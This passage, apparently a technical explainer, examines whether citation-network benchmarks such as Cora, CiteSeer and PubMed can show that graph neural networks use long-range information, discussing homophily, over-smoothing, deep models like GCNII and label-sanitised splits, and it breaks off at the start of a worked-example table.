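# Testing whether graph neural networks use long-range information: what citation-network benchmarks can and cannot measure

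## What has to be shown: citation datasets, message passing and long-range information

A graph neural network (GNN) computes a representation for each node of a graph from the features of the nodes and the edges between them. In chemistry the nodes may be atoms and the edges bonds; in a recommendation system they may be customers and purchases. Most GNNs work by message passing. Each layer updates a node from its direct neighbours, so information from more distant nodes has to travel edge by edge through several layers. This information often degrades along the way, and researchers have proposed many architectures designed to carry it better. Long-range information is information at nodes many hops from the node whose label the network has to predict. A hop is one edge along a shortest path, and nodes k hops apart are at distance k.

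The most readily available tests for new architectures were three citation networks, Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed, on which researchers have compared GNNs since 2016. It is doubtful whether scores on them reveal anything about a model's use of long-range information. In *Hierarchical Graph Neural Nets Can Capture Long-Range Interactions*, Rampášek and Wolf (2021) tested their own long-range architecture on all three and called the datasets "not directly suitable" for testing long-range use.

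### The three datasets

All three datasets are collections of scientific papers. Each paper is a node with one label, its topic, and each citation is an edge. Cora's papers are about machine learning, and the *Cora readme* (2012) lists their topics as neural networks, rule learning, reinforcement learning, probabilistic methods, theory, genetic algorithms and case-based methods. PubMed's papers all concern diabetes, and LINQS, the research group that distributes the data, sorts them into experimental diabetes, type 1 and type 2.

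The features come from the words of each paper. In Cora and CiteSeer, each feature is a 0 or a 1 that records whether one dictionary word occurs in the paper. In PubMed, each feature is a word's TF-IDF weight, which rises with how often the paper uses the word and falls with how many other papers use it.

| | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers (nodes) | 2,708 | 3,327 | 19,717 |
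| Citation links (edges) | 5,429 | 4,732 | 44,338 |
| Topics (classes) | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| Features per paper | 1,433 | 3,703 | 500 |
| Training labels, standard split | 140 | 120 | 60 |
| Label rate | 5.2% | 3.6% | 0.3% |

These sizes come from *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016), which introduced the graph convolutional network (GCN), still the usual baseline. Other sources give slightly different counts. *Uplifting Message Passing Neural Network with Graph Original Information* (Liu, Zhang and Guan, 2022) counts 5,278 edges in Cora, 4,552 in CiteSeer and 44,324 in PubMed, most likely because it drops repeated links and links from a paper to itself. The dataset page *Citeseer* lists 3,312 papers, while the benchmark version has 3,327.

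*Pitfalls of Graph Neural Network Evaluation* (Shchur, Mumme and colleagues, 2018) kept only the largest connected piece of each citation graph, which left 2,485 papers in Cora, 2,110 in CiteSeer and all 19,717 in PubMed. So about 1,200 CiteSeer papers, more than a third of the dataset, have no citation path to the largest piece of the graph. A model that passes messages only along citations cannot reach most of CiteSeer from those papers, however many layers it has, so it has no very distant information to use for them.

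### Many papers, few labels

The task is semi-supervised node classification. During training the model has the whole graph, including the word vectors and citations of the test papers, but it lacks most of the labels. The training loss counts only errors on the labelled papers, but the prediction for a labelled paper also depends on the papers around it. The words of an unlabelled paper, even a test paper, therefore affect the learned weights if that paper is close enough to a labelled one. Citations are treated as undirected edges, so if paper i cites paper j, information can pass both ways between them.

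The standard split assigns 20 papers per class to training, 500 papers to validation and 1,000 to testing. The label rate is the number of training papers divided by the total number of papers. Cora has seven classes, so it has 140 training labels for 2,708 papers, a rate of 5.2%. CiteSeer has 120 for 3,327 papers (3.6%), and PubMed, with three classes, has 60 for 19,717 (0.3%). *Simple GNNs with Low Rank Non-parametric Aggregators* (Vinas and Amini, 2023) gives PubMed's rate as about 5%, which is actually Cora's rate. The validation set is much larger than the training set, and on PubMed it is more than eight times the size. Researchers don't use the validation labels to fit the weights, but they do use them to choose settings and decide when to stop training.

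Most papers cite Sen, Namata and colleagues (2008), *Collective Classification in Network Data*, for the datasets. The split came later, from Yang, Cohen and Salakhutdinov (2016), *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning with Graph Embeddings*, and is also commonly called the Planetoid split, after the method that paper presented. Yang and colleagues drew 20 training papers per class and 1,000 test papers at random and left the rest unlabelled. They had no validation set because they tuned their settings on a separate random draw. They also published lists of the nodes in each set. Kipf and Welling used those lists and set aside 500 of the unlabelled papers for validation, as did the designers of the graph attention network (GAT), another early and much-copied GNN.

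The split then stayed in use because reusing it was convenient. Kipf and Welling used the same split as the Planetoid paper, so they could copy most of their baseline scores from it, and later researchers could save the same work. Shchur and colleagues describe authors who repeated the earlier settings because they perceived them as standard. Nobody chose the 20 training papers per class based on their distance from the test papers.

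The split is also a single draw, and both model rankings and accuracy can change with another. Shchur and colleagues ran four GNNs on it and then on another random split of the same sizes. GAT came first on Cora and CiteSeer with the original split, but GCN did with the new one. GCN's accuracy on PubMed fell from 79.0% to 69.5%. Later work introduced splits that put 60% of the papers into training, so "accuracy on Cora" can refer to quite different tasks in different studies.

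### One layer of message passing

The GCN layer is the simplest to write down. For a node i it reads

$$h_i^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\sum_{j \in N(i) \cup \{i\}} \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_i d_j}}\, h_j^{(l)} W^{(l)}\right)$$

Here $h_j^{(l)}$ is the vector that node j holds after l layers, and $h_j^{(0)}$ is its feature vector. $N(i)$ is the set of i's direct neighbours, and $d_i$ is the number of those neighbours plus one, because each node also counts as its own neighbour. $W^{(l)}$ is a matrix of trained weights shared by all nodes, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, often one that turns negative numbers into zero. Kipf and Welling write the same rule for all nodes at once as $H^{(l+1)} = \sigma(\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\tilde{A}\tilde{D}^{-1/2}H^{(l)}W^{(l)})$, where $\tilde{A}$ is the matrix recording which nodes are neighbours, including each node as its own, and $\tilde{D}$ is the diagonal matrix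 of the values $d_i$. Each layer computes a weighted sum of a node's own vector and its neighbours' vectors, multiplies it by $W^{(l)}$ and applies $\sigma$.

Suppose three papers form a chain, where A cites B and B cites C. Counting themselves, A and C have two neighbours each and B has three. Each paper has a single feature, 1 for C and 0 for the other two, and the weights are set to 1 so that only the summing changes the values. After one layer, B holds $1/\sqrt{6}$, about 0.41, and C holds 0.5. A still holds 0, because it sums only its own feature and B's, which both started at 0. In the second layer, A receives $1/\sqrt{6}$ of B's new value, so it ends up with 1/6, which came from C through B.

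The same argument works at any depth. If each node's vector after l layers depends only on nodes up to l hops away, then the next layer, which combines a node's vector with those of its neighbours, can only bring in information from nodes up to l + 1 hops away. The receptive field of a node is the set of nodes whose features can affect its output, and L message-passing layers give it a radius of L hops. Kipf and Welling's main model had two layers, so however it is trained, its prediction for a paper depends only on papers at most two citations away.

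Those two hops improve accuracy considerably. Li, Han and Wu (2018), in *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning*, report 56% accuracy for a two-layer network that ignores the graph, 71% for one GCN layer and 80% for two. More layers improve accuracy much less. Kipf and Welling tried up to ten layers on the citation networks, this time with all the labels, and got their best results with two or three.

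Some GNNs avoid the one-hop-per-layer limit. A graph transformer lets nodes exchange information through attention, usually between all pairs. A virtual node, an extra node linked to every other node, puts all pairs within two hops of each other.

### Under-reaching, over-smoothing and over-squashing

Three terms describe what goes wrong between distant nodes and in deep networks, and papers often mix them up.

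Under-reaching means that the network has too few layers for information to travel from one node to another. A one-layer GCN cannot pass information from C to A, whatever its weights. The term comes from Alon and Yahav (2020), *On the Bottleneck of Graph Neural Networks and its Practical Implications*.

Over-smoothing means that node representations grow more alike with each layer, until the classifier can no longer tell the nodes apart. In the chain above, A and C start at 0 and 1, and each layer halves the gap between them. After ten layers the gap is below 0.001.

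Over-squashing means that information from a distant node can reach its target but has to share a fixed-size vector with information from too many other nodes. In a binary tree seven levels deep, information from 128 leaves has to fit into one vector at the root. In *Understanding over-squashing and bottlenecks on graphs via curvature*, Topping, Di Giovanni and colleagues (2021) trace over-squashing to edges that act as narrow bridges between parts of the graph.

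*Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (2026) describes over-squashing as too little mixing, whereas over-smoothing is too much. Either can ruin a deep network, so a falling score is hard to interpret. Alon and Yahav point out that researchers had mostly demonstrated over-smoothing on short-range tasks such as classifying papers by subject, where extra layers may have added no useful information.

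It is not settled whether over-squashing depends on distance. *Short-Range Oversquashing* (2025) describes a task that never requires more than two hops. Message-passing networks get worse at it as the graphs grow, although the training signal (the gradient) hardly weakens. On a second task, which sends information around a ring, accuracy and gradient collapse together as the distance increases. The term seems to cover two separate problems: crowding, which can occur within two hops, and a gradient that fades with depth. In *Oversmoothing, Oversquashing, Heterophily, Long-Range, and more*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica (2025) argue more generally that the field has turned beliefs about these effects into universal claims, and they offer counterexamples. *Position: Don't be Afraid of Over-Smoothing And Over-Squashing* (2026) questions whether over-squashing matters much in practical applications.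 An evaluator can identify under-reaching from the architecture, but needs an experiment to identify the other two.

### Can reach, does use, needs

"This model captures long-range information" can mean at least three things.

It can mean that the model *can reach* distant nodes. This is a claim about architecture, and counting layers settles it.

Using long-range information can mean that a trained model *does use* distant nodes, so that changing the features of a paper six hops away appreciably changes the output. This depends on the model's weights, so testing it requires measuring the effect in a trained model.

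Or it can mean that the task *needs* distant nodes, so that no predictor using only nearby nodes could do as well as one that also uses distant ones. This is a property of the data and doesn't depend on any trained model. Alon and Yahav call the distance a task requires its problem radius. They concede that it is generally unknown in advance and that people estimate it by trying different numbers of layers. The estimate is rough. If deep networks fail because of over-squashing, the best depth is lower than the distance the task needs. An extra layer can also help for reasons unrelated to distance. In their synthetic experiments, Alon and Yahav add one layer beyond the required radius only to give the network another nonlinear step.

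A GNN can have enough layers to reach distant nodes without making good use of their information. Alon and Yahav took GNNs that another researcher had already tuned on QM9, a dataset of about 130,000 small molecules. The average molecule is a little over six hops across, and most of the models had eight layers, enough for every atom to reach every other in at least 90% of the molecules. Yet when Alon and Yahav rewired the last layer to join all pairs of atoms, the error fell by 42% on average. Models with ten layers and no rewiring showed no improvement. This suggests that the original models made poor use of distant atoms they could already reach. But that is an inference from scores, and a layer that joins all pairs also gives every atom a summary of the whole molecule, which might help for other reasons.

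Rampášek and Wolf added a virtual node to a two-layer GCN, which put every paper in the Cora citation network within reach of every other, and accuracy fell from 80.90% to 31.67%. This drop does not show whether the model used the distant papers. It may have ignored them, or it may have used them so heavily that a signal from the whole graph drowned out the local one.

A model can also use information that the task does not need. In the earlier chain of three papers, with two layers and all weights set to 1, A's output is about 0.42 times its own feature, plus 0.34 times B's, plus 0.17 times C's. The model therefore uses C's feature, and changing that feature changes A's output. But if all three papers are on the same topic and the feature marks that topic perfectly, the task does not need C, because A's own feature gives the answer.

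A model that uses distant nodes must be able to reach them. If a task needs information from a given distance, a model that solves it must be using that information. A good score can therefore show that a model uses distant information only if someone has first established that the task needs it. Citation networks seem unlikely to need it, since papers mostly cite papers on their own topic, and Alon and Yahav set them aside as short-range problems. A large graph does not establish the need either. *On Measuring Long-Range Interactions in Graph Neural Networks* (Bamberger, Gutteridge and colleagues, 2025) defines range for both tasks and trained models, and notes that a long-range task requires a graph with distant nodes, but that having such a graph does not make the task long-range.

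### How many hops is long?

No fixed number of hops counts as long-range. In a section called "How Long is Long-Range?", Alon and Yahav calculate a capacity limit for their binary-tree task. A GCN whose vectors hold 32 numbers cannot fit the data perfectly beyond a depth of seven, because the vector cannot distinguish enough cases. In practice, GCN did worse, reaching only 70% training accuracy at depth four. These figures apply only to that tree and vector size. In an average QM9 molecule, the longest distance between two atoms is less than seven hops, and in a graph with a virtual node, all nodes are within two hops of each other.

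A claim about long-range information therefore has to name the graph and the number of hops. For example, an evaluator can check the claim that a model uses papers four citations away on PubMed. Measuring distance in hops is itself a convention. Bamberger and colleagues measure range both in hops and in resistance distance, which treats the graph as an electrical circuit and counts two nodes as closer when many routes join them.

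## Checking the standard splits: why local models do well on them

The simplest way to test a new architecture is to train it on the standard split of Cora, CiteSeer or PubMed and compare its accuracy with a two-layer GCN's. If distant papers mattered much for the task, a model that can use information from them should be clearly more accurate than the GCN. Often it is not, and the usual explanation is that papers mostly cite other papers on their own topic.

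### Edge homophily

Edge homophily is the fraction of edges that join two nodes of the same class. Ma, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Is Homophily a Necessity for Graph Neural Networks?*, define it as

$$h = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{(j,k)\in E}\mathbb{1}(y_j = y_k)$$

Here $E$ is the set of edges and $y_j$ is the class of node $j$. The term in the sum is 1 if the two classes match and 0 if they differ.

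*Open-World Lifelong Graph Learning* (2023) lists 8,550 same-topic links and 2,006 cross-topic links in Cora, which gives an edge homophily of 0.81. (These totals count each citation twice, once in each direction.) The same calculation gives 0.74 for CiteSeer and 0.80 for PubMed. *DuConTE* (2026) reports nearly the same values for Cora (0.810) and CiteSeer (0.745).

The same homophily is stronger evidence that citations follow topic when there are more classes. If citations were unrelated to topic, a network with seven equally common topics would have a homophily of 1/7, or 0.14, and one with three would have 0.33. *How Graph Structure and Label Dependencies Contribute to Node Classification* (Lemberger and Saillenfest, 2024) uses a related measure, assortativity, which is 0 when nodes mix at random and 1 when every edge joins two nodes of the same class. Assortativity is 0.771 for Cora,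 0.686 for PubMed and 0.675 for CiteSeer. PubMed's homophily is almost as high as Cora's, but more of it is due to chance because PubMed has fewer classes.

### Why averaging over neighbours helps

Suppose that each paper is on one of two topics and has a single feature, with mean 1 for one topic and −1 for the other and random noise of standard deviation 1. A classifier that guesses the topic from the sign of a paper's own feature is wrong 16% of the time. Suppose it instead uses the sign of the average over the paper and five neighbours, four on the paper's own topic and one on the other. For a paper on the first topic, the neighbour on the other topic lowers the mean from 1 to 0.67, but averaging six values reduces the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to 0.41, so the error rate falls to about 5%.

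Liu and colleagues analyse a two-class case of this kind and show that averaging can also do harm. If half of a node's neighbours belong to each class, the averaged feature cannot distinguish the classes. In the example above, averaging over five neighbours without including the paper's own value increases the error whenever homophily is between about 0.28 and 0.72.

Ma and colleagues prove a more general result for one GCN layer. They assume that nodes of the same class draw their features, and the classes of their neighbours, from the same distributions. The probability that a node's averaged representation lies farther than t from the mean for its class is then at most

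$$2\,l\,\exp\left(-\frac{d\,t^2}{2\rho^2B^2l}\right)$$

where d is the number of neighbours, l the number of features, B a limit on the size of any feature and ρ the largest singular value of the weight matrix. The bound shrinks exponentially as d grows. A paper with many direct neighbours therefore has little noise left for more distant papers to remove.

Citations improve accuracy on the real datasets. Lemberger and Saillenfest compared GCN with a network that uses only each paper's words, with 20 training papers per class and several random splits. Accuracy was higher with GCN, rising from 58.5% to 80.8% on Cora, from 59.8% to 69.1% on CiteSeer and from 71.2% to 80.2% on PubMed. When they put 81% of the papers into training, the gain on PubMed shrank to half a point (88.7% to 89.2%).

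### Label imprinting

Nearby papers can also help through the training labels, because an unlabelled paper's words affect the learned weights if it is close to a labelled one. Suppose a labelled paper on genetic algorithms cites an unlabelled test paper. Training adjusts the weights so that the mixture of the two papers' words produces the label "genetic algorithms". When the network classifies the test paper, that paper's words then push the output towards the same label. On Cora, two papers linked by a citation share a topic 81% of the time, so this push usually helps.

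This benefit is label imprinting, which Rampášek and Wolf describe as a potential effect but did not measure separately. Cora's papers have 3.9 neighbours on average, so its 140 training papers have at most about 550 direct neighbours, a fifth of the dataset. PubMed's 60 training papers have at most about 270, just over 1% of the dataset. These counts are rough and would be higher if the training papers had more neighbours than average. Even so, imprinting on direct neighbours can explain very little of the accuracy on PubMed, though a second layer extends the effect to papers two hops away.

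### How agreement fades with distance

A toy model shows how quickly the advantage of nearby papers might fade. Assume seven equally common topics, and assume that each step along a citation leads to a paper on the same topic with probability 0.81 and to each of the other six topics with equal probability. After k random steps, the probability of being at a paper on the starting topic is

$$p_k = \frac{1}{7} + \frac{6}{7}(0.778)^k$$

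The 1/7 is the level expected by chance. The 0.778 is the chance of staying on the starting topic (0.81) minus the chance of returning to it from some other topic (0.032). It is the share of the above-chance agreement that remains after each step, and it is very close to the assortativity of 0.771 that Lemberger and Saillenfest report for Cora. The formula gives 0.81 after one step, 0.66 after two, 0.55 after three and 0.46 after four.

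Distant papers still carry some information in this model. A paper four steps away has a 46% chance of sharing the starting paper's topic and a 9% chance of having each of the other topics. *Crowdsourced Homophily Ties Based Graph Annotation Via Large Language Model* (2025) includes a proof, under the same kind of assumption, that a node's own class remains the most common at any number of hops. A graph neural network could therefore learn something from distant papers, but closer ones would usually give it better evidence.

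Real agreement seems to fade more slowly. Mueller, Starck and colleagues (2023), in *Extended Graph Assessment Metrics for Regression and Weighted Graphs*, computed the share of same-topic papers around each paper and averaged it over all papers:

| Neighbourhood | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 1 hop | 0.825 | 0.706 | 0.792 |
| Within 2 hops | 0.775 | 0.754 | 0.761 |
| Within 3 hops | 0.663 | 0.712 | 0.687 |

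The comparison with the toy model is approximate. The three-hop figures include papers one and two hops away, so agreement at exactly three hops on Cora is probably below 0.663 and could be close to the toy model's 0.55. A random walk can also double back, so after three steps it is often fewer than three hops from its start. On CiteSeer, agreement rises between one hop and two, which the toy model cannot reproduce.

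*Graph Soft-Contrastive Learning via Neighborhood Ranking* (Ning, Wang and colleagues, 2022) measured agreement separately at exactly one, two, three, four and five hops on 11 graphs, eight of them with high homophily, and found that it declined with distance on all of them.

### Long-range models on the standard split

Rampášek and Wolf compared local and long-range models under the same conditions, training each for 200 epochs, keeping the version with the best validation score and averaging test accuracy over three runs. Their model, HGNet, merges neighbouring papers into clusters, passes messages between the clusters and sends the results back to the papers. Its two variants, EdgePool and Louvain, form the clusters differently. An earlier hierarchical model, g-U-Net, builds its smaller graphs by selecting papers instead of merging them.

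| Model | Type | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | local | 81.97% | 70.10% | 76.27% |
| GCN | local | 80.90% | 70.00% | 77.70% |
| ChebNet | local | 79.43% | 69.40% | 78.03% |
| GIN | local | 71.80% | 56.33% | 73.63% |
| HGNet (Louvain) | hierarchical | 81.03% | 68.60% | 77.50% |
| HGNet (EdgePool) | hierarchical | 80.60% | 68.37% | 76.73% |
| g-U-Net | hierarchical | 80.03% | 66.60% | 77.10% |
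| GCN with virtual node | global | 31.67% | 23.77% | 42.63% |

Rampášek and Wolf describe the hierarchical models as slightly behind GAT, GCN and ChebNet. This is true on CiteSeer but not on Cora, where all three hierarchical models beat ChebNet and one narrowly beats GCN. These differences are small. With 1,000 test papers, an accuracy of 81% has a standard error of about 1.2 points from the choice of test papers alone, so Cora's results are best read as a tie between the hierarchical models and the better local ones. GIN's low score also shows that a local model can do badly.

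They attribute the results to high homophily and conclude that information from the whole graph is not vital on these datasets. The tie is consistent with this, but it would also occur if distant papers were useful and the hierarchical models had failed to learn from them.

The virtual node's collapse adds little to the case, because it looks like a training failure. About 30% of Cora's papers belong to its most common topic, neural networks, so a model that gave every paper that label would score about as well as the 31.67% in the table. If distant papers were just useless, a well-trained model should still get much of its accuracy from the paper's own words. The virtual node can also help on other data. In the same study, it raised GCN's accuracy from 71.56% to 79.66% on D&D, a set of protein graphs. On the resampled citation splits, a one-layer version did about as well as GCN, and only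 the deeper versions collapsed.

### Label propagation with simple models

Replacing the GNN with a much simpler method also shows how little these datasets require. Label propagation uses no features and has no trained weights. It repeatedly spreads the known labels along the edges, so each unlabelled node takes on the labels common around it. *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026) notes that strong homophily makes this process more accurate.

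Huang, He and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Label Propagation and Simple Models Out-performs Graph Neural Networks*, combined it with a classifier that ignores the graph. The classifier first predicts each paper's topic from its words. A correction step then spreads the classifier's errors on the training papers to their neighbours, on the assumption that linked papers tend to produce similar errors. A final step resets the training papers to their true labels and smooths all the predictions by repeating

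$$G^{(t+1)} = (1-\alpha)G + \alpha S G^{(t)}$$

until they stop changing. $G$ holds the starting predictions, $S$ is the normalised matrix of citations and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the neighbours get.

On Cora, label propagation alone reached 86.50%, against 85.77% for a plain GCN. A linear classifier scored 73.85% by itself and 89.05% with the two propagation steps. The best published GNN score Huang and colleagues found was 88.49%. GNNs scored slightly higher on the other two datasets, with 77.99% against 77.06% on CiteSeer and 90.30% against 89.99% on PubMed.

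These results come from random splits with 60% of the papers in training, which makes spreading labels much easier. A paper with four neighbours then has a 97% chance that at least one of them is a training paper, compared with 19% at Cora's standard label rate of 5.2%. Label propagation can also use distant labels, because repeating the update until nothing changes spreads each label across an entire connected part of the graph, though its weight shrinks by a factor of α at every step. Huang and colleagues therefore show that a method can score highly on these datasets without learning to use distant papers, but not that distant papers have no effect.

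### The argument from homophily

The case against using these datasets as a long-range test has four steps:

1. Most citations join papers on the same topic.
2. A paper's own words and those of its near neighbours are therefore usually enough to identify its topic.
3. Distant papers add little accuracy beyond that.
4. A high score therefore does not show that a model uses distant papers.

The link counts show that most citations join papers on the same topic. Two-layer GCNs reach about 81% accuracy on Cora without any information from beyond two hops, which is direct evidence that nearby papers are usually enough to predict a paper's topic.

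If a two-layer model can reach 81%, another model's 81% is no evidence that it uses papers six hops away. The stronger claim that long-range models have nothing to gain on these datasets also depends on whether distant papers add accuracy. If a long-range model clearly beat every local model, long-range information would be one possible explanation for its lead.

There is some evidence for the stronger claim on PubMed. *Demystifying Structural Disparity in Graph Neural Networks* (2023) examines whether accuracy changes as the neighborhoods of test nodes, up to three hops away, differ more from those of training nodes. The expected pattern appeared on most datasets but not on PubMed, possibly because PubMed "does not rely on higher-order information". This explanation is tentative and rests on one exception, and the results below make the stronger claim doubtful on Cora.

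### High homophily does not make a task local

High homophily does not always mean that a task is local. In *Towards Quantifying Long-Range Interactions in Graph Machine Learning*, Liang, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and colleagues (2025) built classification tasks on city road networks, with labels that depend on junctions up to 16 hops away. London's network has an edge homophily of 0.76, slightly higher than CiteSeer's. Neighbouring junctions often have the same label because the areas around them largely overlap. But a junction's own features, such as its position and the types of road that meet there, are not enough to determine its label.

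PascalVOC-SP, a dataset of image regions in the Long Range Graph Benchmark, has even higher homophily (0.92). It is a weaker counterexample because researchers disagree about how much its task depends on distant information.

Homophily describes how labels are arranged on a graph, but whether a model needs distant nodes also depends on how informative the nearby features are. In citation networks, the words of a paper and its neighbours are good evidence of its topic. *Alleviating Over-Smoothing via Aggregation over Compact Manifolds* (2024) describes replacing the words of all validation and test papers with zeros to create a task that needs more layers. The citations and topics stay the same, so Cora's homophily is still 0.81, but a test paper has no words of its own and many of its neighbours may have none either.

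### Accuracy falls with depth, for several reasons

If a task depends on distant nodes, deeper message-passing networks should do better, at least until they become too hard to train. Liang and colleagues tested this with seven GNNs, including GCN, GAT and three graph transformers, using 2, 4, 8 and 16 layers. Accuracy rose with depth on the road networks for every model they could run, but it gradually fell on Cora. They attribute the fall to the task being local and to problems that come with depth.

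Those two causes are hard to separate. If the extra layers brought in useless information and the network could learn to ignore it, accuracy would level off. A steep fall means that the network is losing information it had before. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Deep Graph Convolutional Networks*, report such a fall for GCN on Cora's standard split, alongside results for their own deep model, GCNII:

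| Layers | GCN | GCNII |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.1% | 82.2% |
| 4 | 80.4% | 82.6% |
| 8 | 69.5% | 84.2% |
| 16 | 64.9% | 84.6% |
| 32 | 60.3% | 85.4% |
| 64 | 28.7% | 85.5% |

A 64-layer GCN scores far below the 58.5% that Lemberger and Saillenfest got from the papers' words alone. Its input still includes those words, so a lack of useful distant papers cannot explain such a low score.

Several things go wrong in deep networks. Kipf and Welling found that GCNs with more than seven layers could become difficult to train without residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output. *Rethinking Message Passing Neural Networks with Diffusion Distance-guided Stress Majorization* (2025) reports that deeper GCNs suffer from over-smoothing and from growing correlation between the dimensions of their node representations, so that the dimensions increasingly duplicate one another. *Measuring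 and Relieving the Over-smoothing Problem for Graph Neural Networks* (2019) points to cross-topic citations, which bring in more noise with each round of message passing. Removing these citations from Cora improved accuracy. Of these problems, only the noise from cross-topic citations has much to do with how local the task is.

The curves also depend on the model and its tuning. Liang and colleagues tested seven models, including GCNII, and describe accuracy on Cora as declining across the models. But Chen and colleagues tuned GCNII separately at each depth and found that it improved up to 64 layers.

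### Whether depth in GCNII means distance

GCNII's results are the most serious challenge to the claim that distant papers add little. Its best score on Cora is more than four points above that of a two-layer GCN. On CiteSeer, its score rises from 68.2% with two layers to 73.4% with 32. On PubMed, the score rises less, from 78.2% with two layers to 80.2% with 16, then drops slightly with more layers.

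One GCNII layer is

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\left((1-\alpha)\tilde{P}H^{(l)} + \alpha H^{(0)}\right)\left((1-\beta_l)I + \beta_l W^{(l)}\right)\right)$$

where $\tilde{P}$ is GCN's usual averaging over neighbours, $H^{(0)}$ is the starting representation and $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The model differs from GCN in two ways. Each layer mixes some of the starting representation back in, with α set to 0.1. The weight matrix $W^{(l)}$ also has less and less effect in later layers, because $\beta_l$ shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/l.

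If $\beta_l$ is very small, GCNII behaves much like an earlier model, APPNP, which spreads predictions as in personalised PageRank. A random walker on the graph returns to its starting paper with a fixed probability at each step, so nearby papers count most and distant ones count a little. Chen and colleagues list APPNP's accuracy on Cora as 83.3%, against 81.5% for GCN. APPNP also leads GCN by 0.7 points on CiteSeer and 1.1 on PubMed.

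The toy model suggests why this works better than plain averaging. After 16 steps of plain averaging, the starting topic has a probability of only 16%, barely above the 14% expected by chance. With a return probability of 0.1, walks of k steps get a weight of $0.1 \times 0.9^k$, so just over half of the weight falls on walks of six steps or fewer. The starting topic then makes up 43% of the weighted mixture, and each other topic about 10%. The model can therefore average over many papers without losing the topic, even though no single distant paper has much influence.

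Some of GCNII's improvement cannot come from reaching more distant papers. Liang and colleagues give Cora's diameter, the longest shortest path between two papers, as 19 hops. With 19 layers, each paper can therefore receive information from every paper it has a path to, and the deepest model's other 45 layers reach no new papers. Most of the gain, however, comes between two and eight layers, where accuracy rises by two points and new information from papers three to eight hops away may well contribute.

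Chen and colleagues also tested the two changes separately. Adding back the starting representation made deep networks much more accurate, but two-layer networks were still the most accurate. Accuracy rose with depth only when they also weakened the effect of the weight matrices. That second change doesn't alter the receptive field, so the benefit of depth depends at least partly on making the network easier to train.

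A higher score for a deeper GCNII therefore does not show how far away its useful information was. Chen and colleagues prove that a simplified, linear GCNII with K layers can give any weight to each number of steps up to K, so it could rely mainly on distant papers or mainly on close ones. However, Liang and colleagues measured the average distance of influence in a GCNII trained on Cora and found that it was below three hops. GCNII's lead is also smaller on easier splits. With 60% of Cora's papers used for training, a 64-layer GCNII scored 88.49%, slightly less than the 89.05% that Huang and colleagues got from a linear classifier with label propagation.

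### Wider propagation when labels are scarce

Distant papers may also become more useful when there are fewer labels. Liao, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *LanczosNet*, tested this with two models that combine information over short and long distances. Both use the Lanczos algorithm, a method for approximating large matrices, to compute many steps of propagation cheaply. One of them, AdaLanczosNet, also adjusts the approximation during training. Liao and colleagues compared them with other GNNs on Cora's standard split and then on random splits with fewer labels, averaging ten runs:

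| Cora labels | 5.2% (standard) | 3% | 1% | 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 82.6% | 56.8% | 48.6% | 41.4% |
| GCN | 80.5% | 74.0% | 61.0% | 52.9% |
| DCNN | 79.7% | 76.7% | 66.4% | 59.0% |
| AdaLanczosNet | 80.4% | 77.7% | 67.5% | 60.8% |

AdaLanczosNet ties with GCN on the standard split and leads it by about eight points when only 0.5% of the papers have labels, which is about 14 papers, or two per topic. DCNN, an older model that also combines information from several distances, comes second on all three smaller training sets. Liao and colleagues suggest that with fewer labels, a model has to spread the information from each label farther across the graph.

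This is plausible, but they did not test it separately. At the lowest label rate, accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 9.0 points for AdaLanczosNet and 7.4 for GCN. All the models used the same random seed in each run, and so presumably the same split, which makes the gap between them more reliable than these figures suggest. But the models differ in more than reach. GAT and GCN both pass messages one hop per layer, yet GAT is 17 points less accurate than GCN with 3% of nodes labelled. Liao and colleagues attribute GAT's poor results partly to its heavy use of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

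The label rate alone does not determine how much wider propagation helps. PubMed's standard split labels only 0.3% of its papers, a lower rate than any in the table, yet the better of the two Lanczos models beats GCN by just half a point, 78.3% to 77.8%. That is 20 labelled papers for each of three topics. When Liao and colleagues cut this to about two per topic, the lead grew to three points, although the standard deviation was more than eight. The number of labelled papers per topic may matter as much as the distance to the nearest labelled paper, and reducing the label rate changes both.

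## Building a label-sanitised split and running models on it

Rampášek and Wolf tried to move the nearest label farther from each test paper without reducing the number of labels. They kept 20 training papers per topic but used a k-hop sanitised split, in which no two papers selected for training, validation or testing lie within k hops of each other. With k = 2, every test paper is at least three citations away from the nearest training paper.

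A label-sanitised split is meant to remove label imprinting between nearby papers. In such a split, a test paper's words can enter a training paper's loss only if a message-passing network has more than k layers. A model that reaches farther than k hops can still benefit if papers that far apart tend to share a topic.

### The procedure

1. Choose k and mark every node as available.
2. Draw an available node at random and add it to a pool.
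3. Bar all nodes within k hops of it from every part of the split.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no available node remains.
5. Draw 20 nodes per class at random from the pool for training.
6. Draw the validation nodes from the rest of the pool, then the test nodes from what is left.

Rampášek and Wolf do not give a stopping rule. The rule in step 4 makes the pool as large as the order of the draws allows. The split removes only the labels of barred papers. The papers themselves stay in the graph, so the model still has their words and passes messages through them.

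The pool is a maximal independent set in a new graph, which has the same nodes but an edge between every pair within k hops of each other in the original. No two nodes in the pool share an edge in the new graph, and no other node can be added without creating such an edge. A different order of draws might still have produced a larger set.

To find the pairs by computer, let $A$ be the matrix with a 1 for each pair of neighbours and $I$ the identity matrix. Then

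$$\left[(A+I)^k\right]_{ij} > 0 \quad\text{exactly when } i \text{ and } j \text{ are at most } k \text{ hops apart.}$$

The identity matrix is needed because $A^2$ alone counts walks of exactly two steps. Two papers that cite each other but have no neighbour in common would have a 0 entry in $A^2$, so both could end up in the pool.

### A worked example

Suppose there are ten papers. Paper 1 is linked to papers 2, 3, 4 and 5. Paper 5 is linked to 6, 6 to 7, 7 to 8 and 9, and 9 to 10. The random order is 3, 6, 1, 10, 2, 8, 5, 4, 9, 7.

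| Paper | k = 1 | k = 2 |
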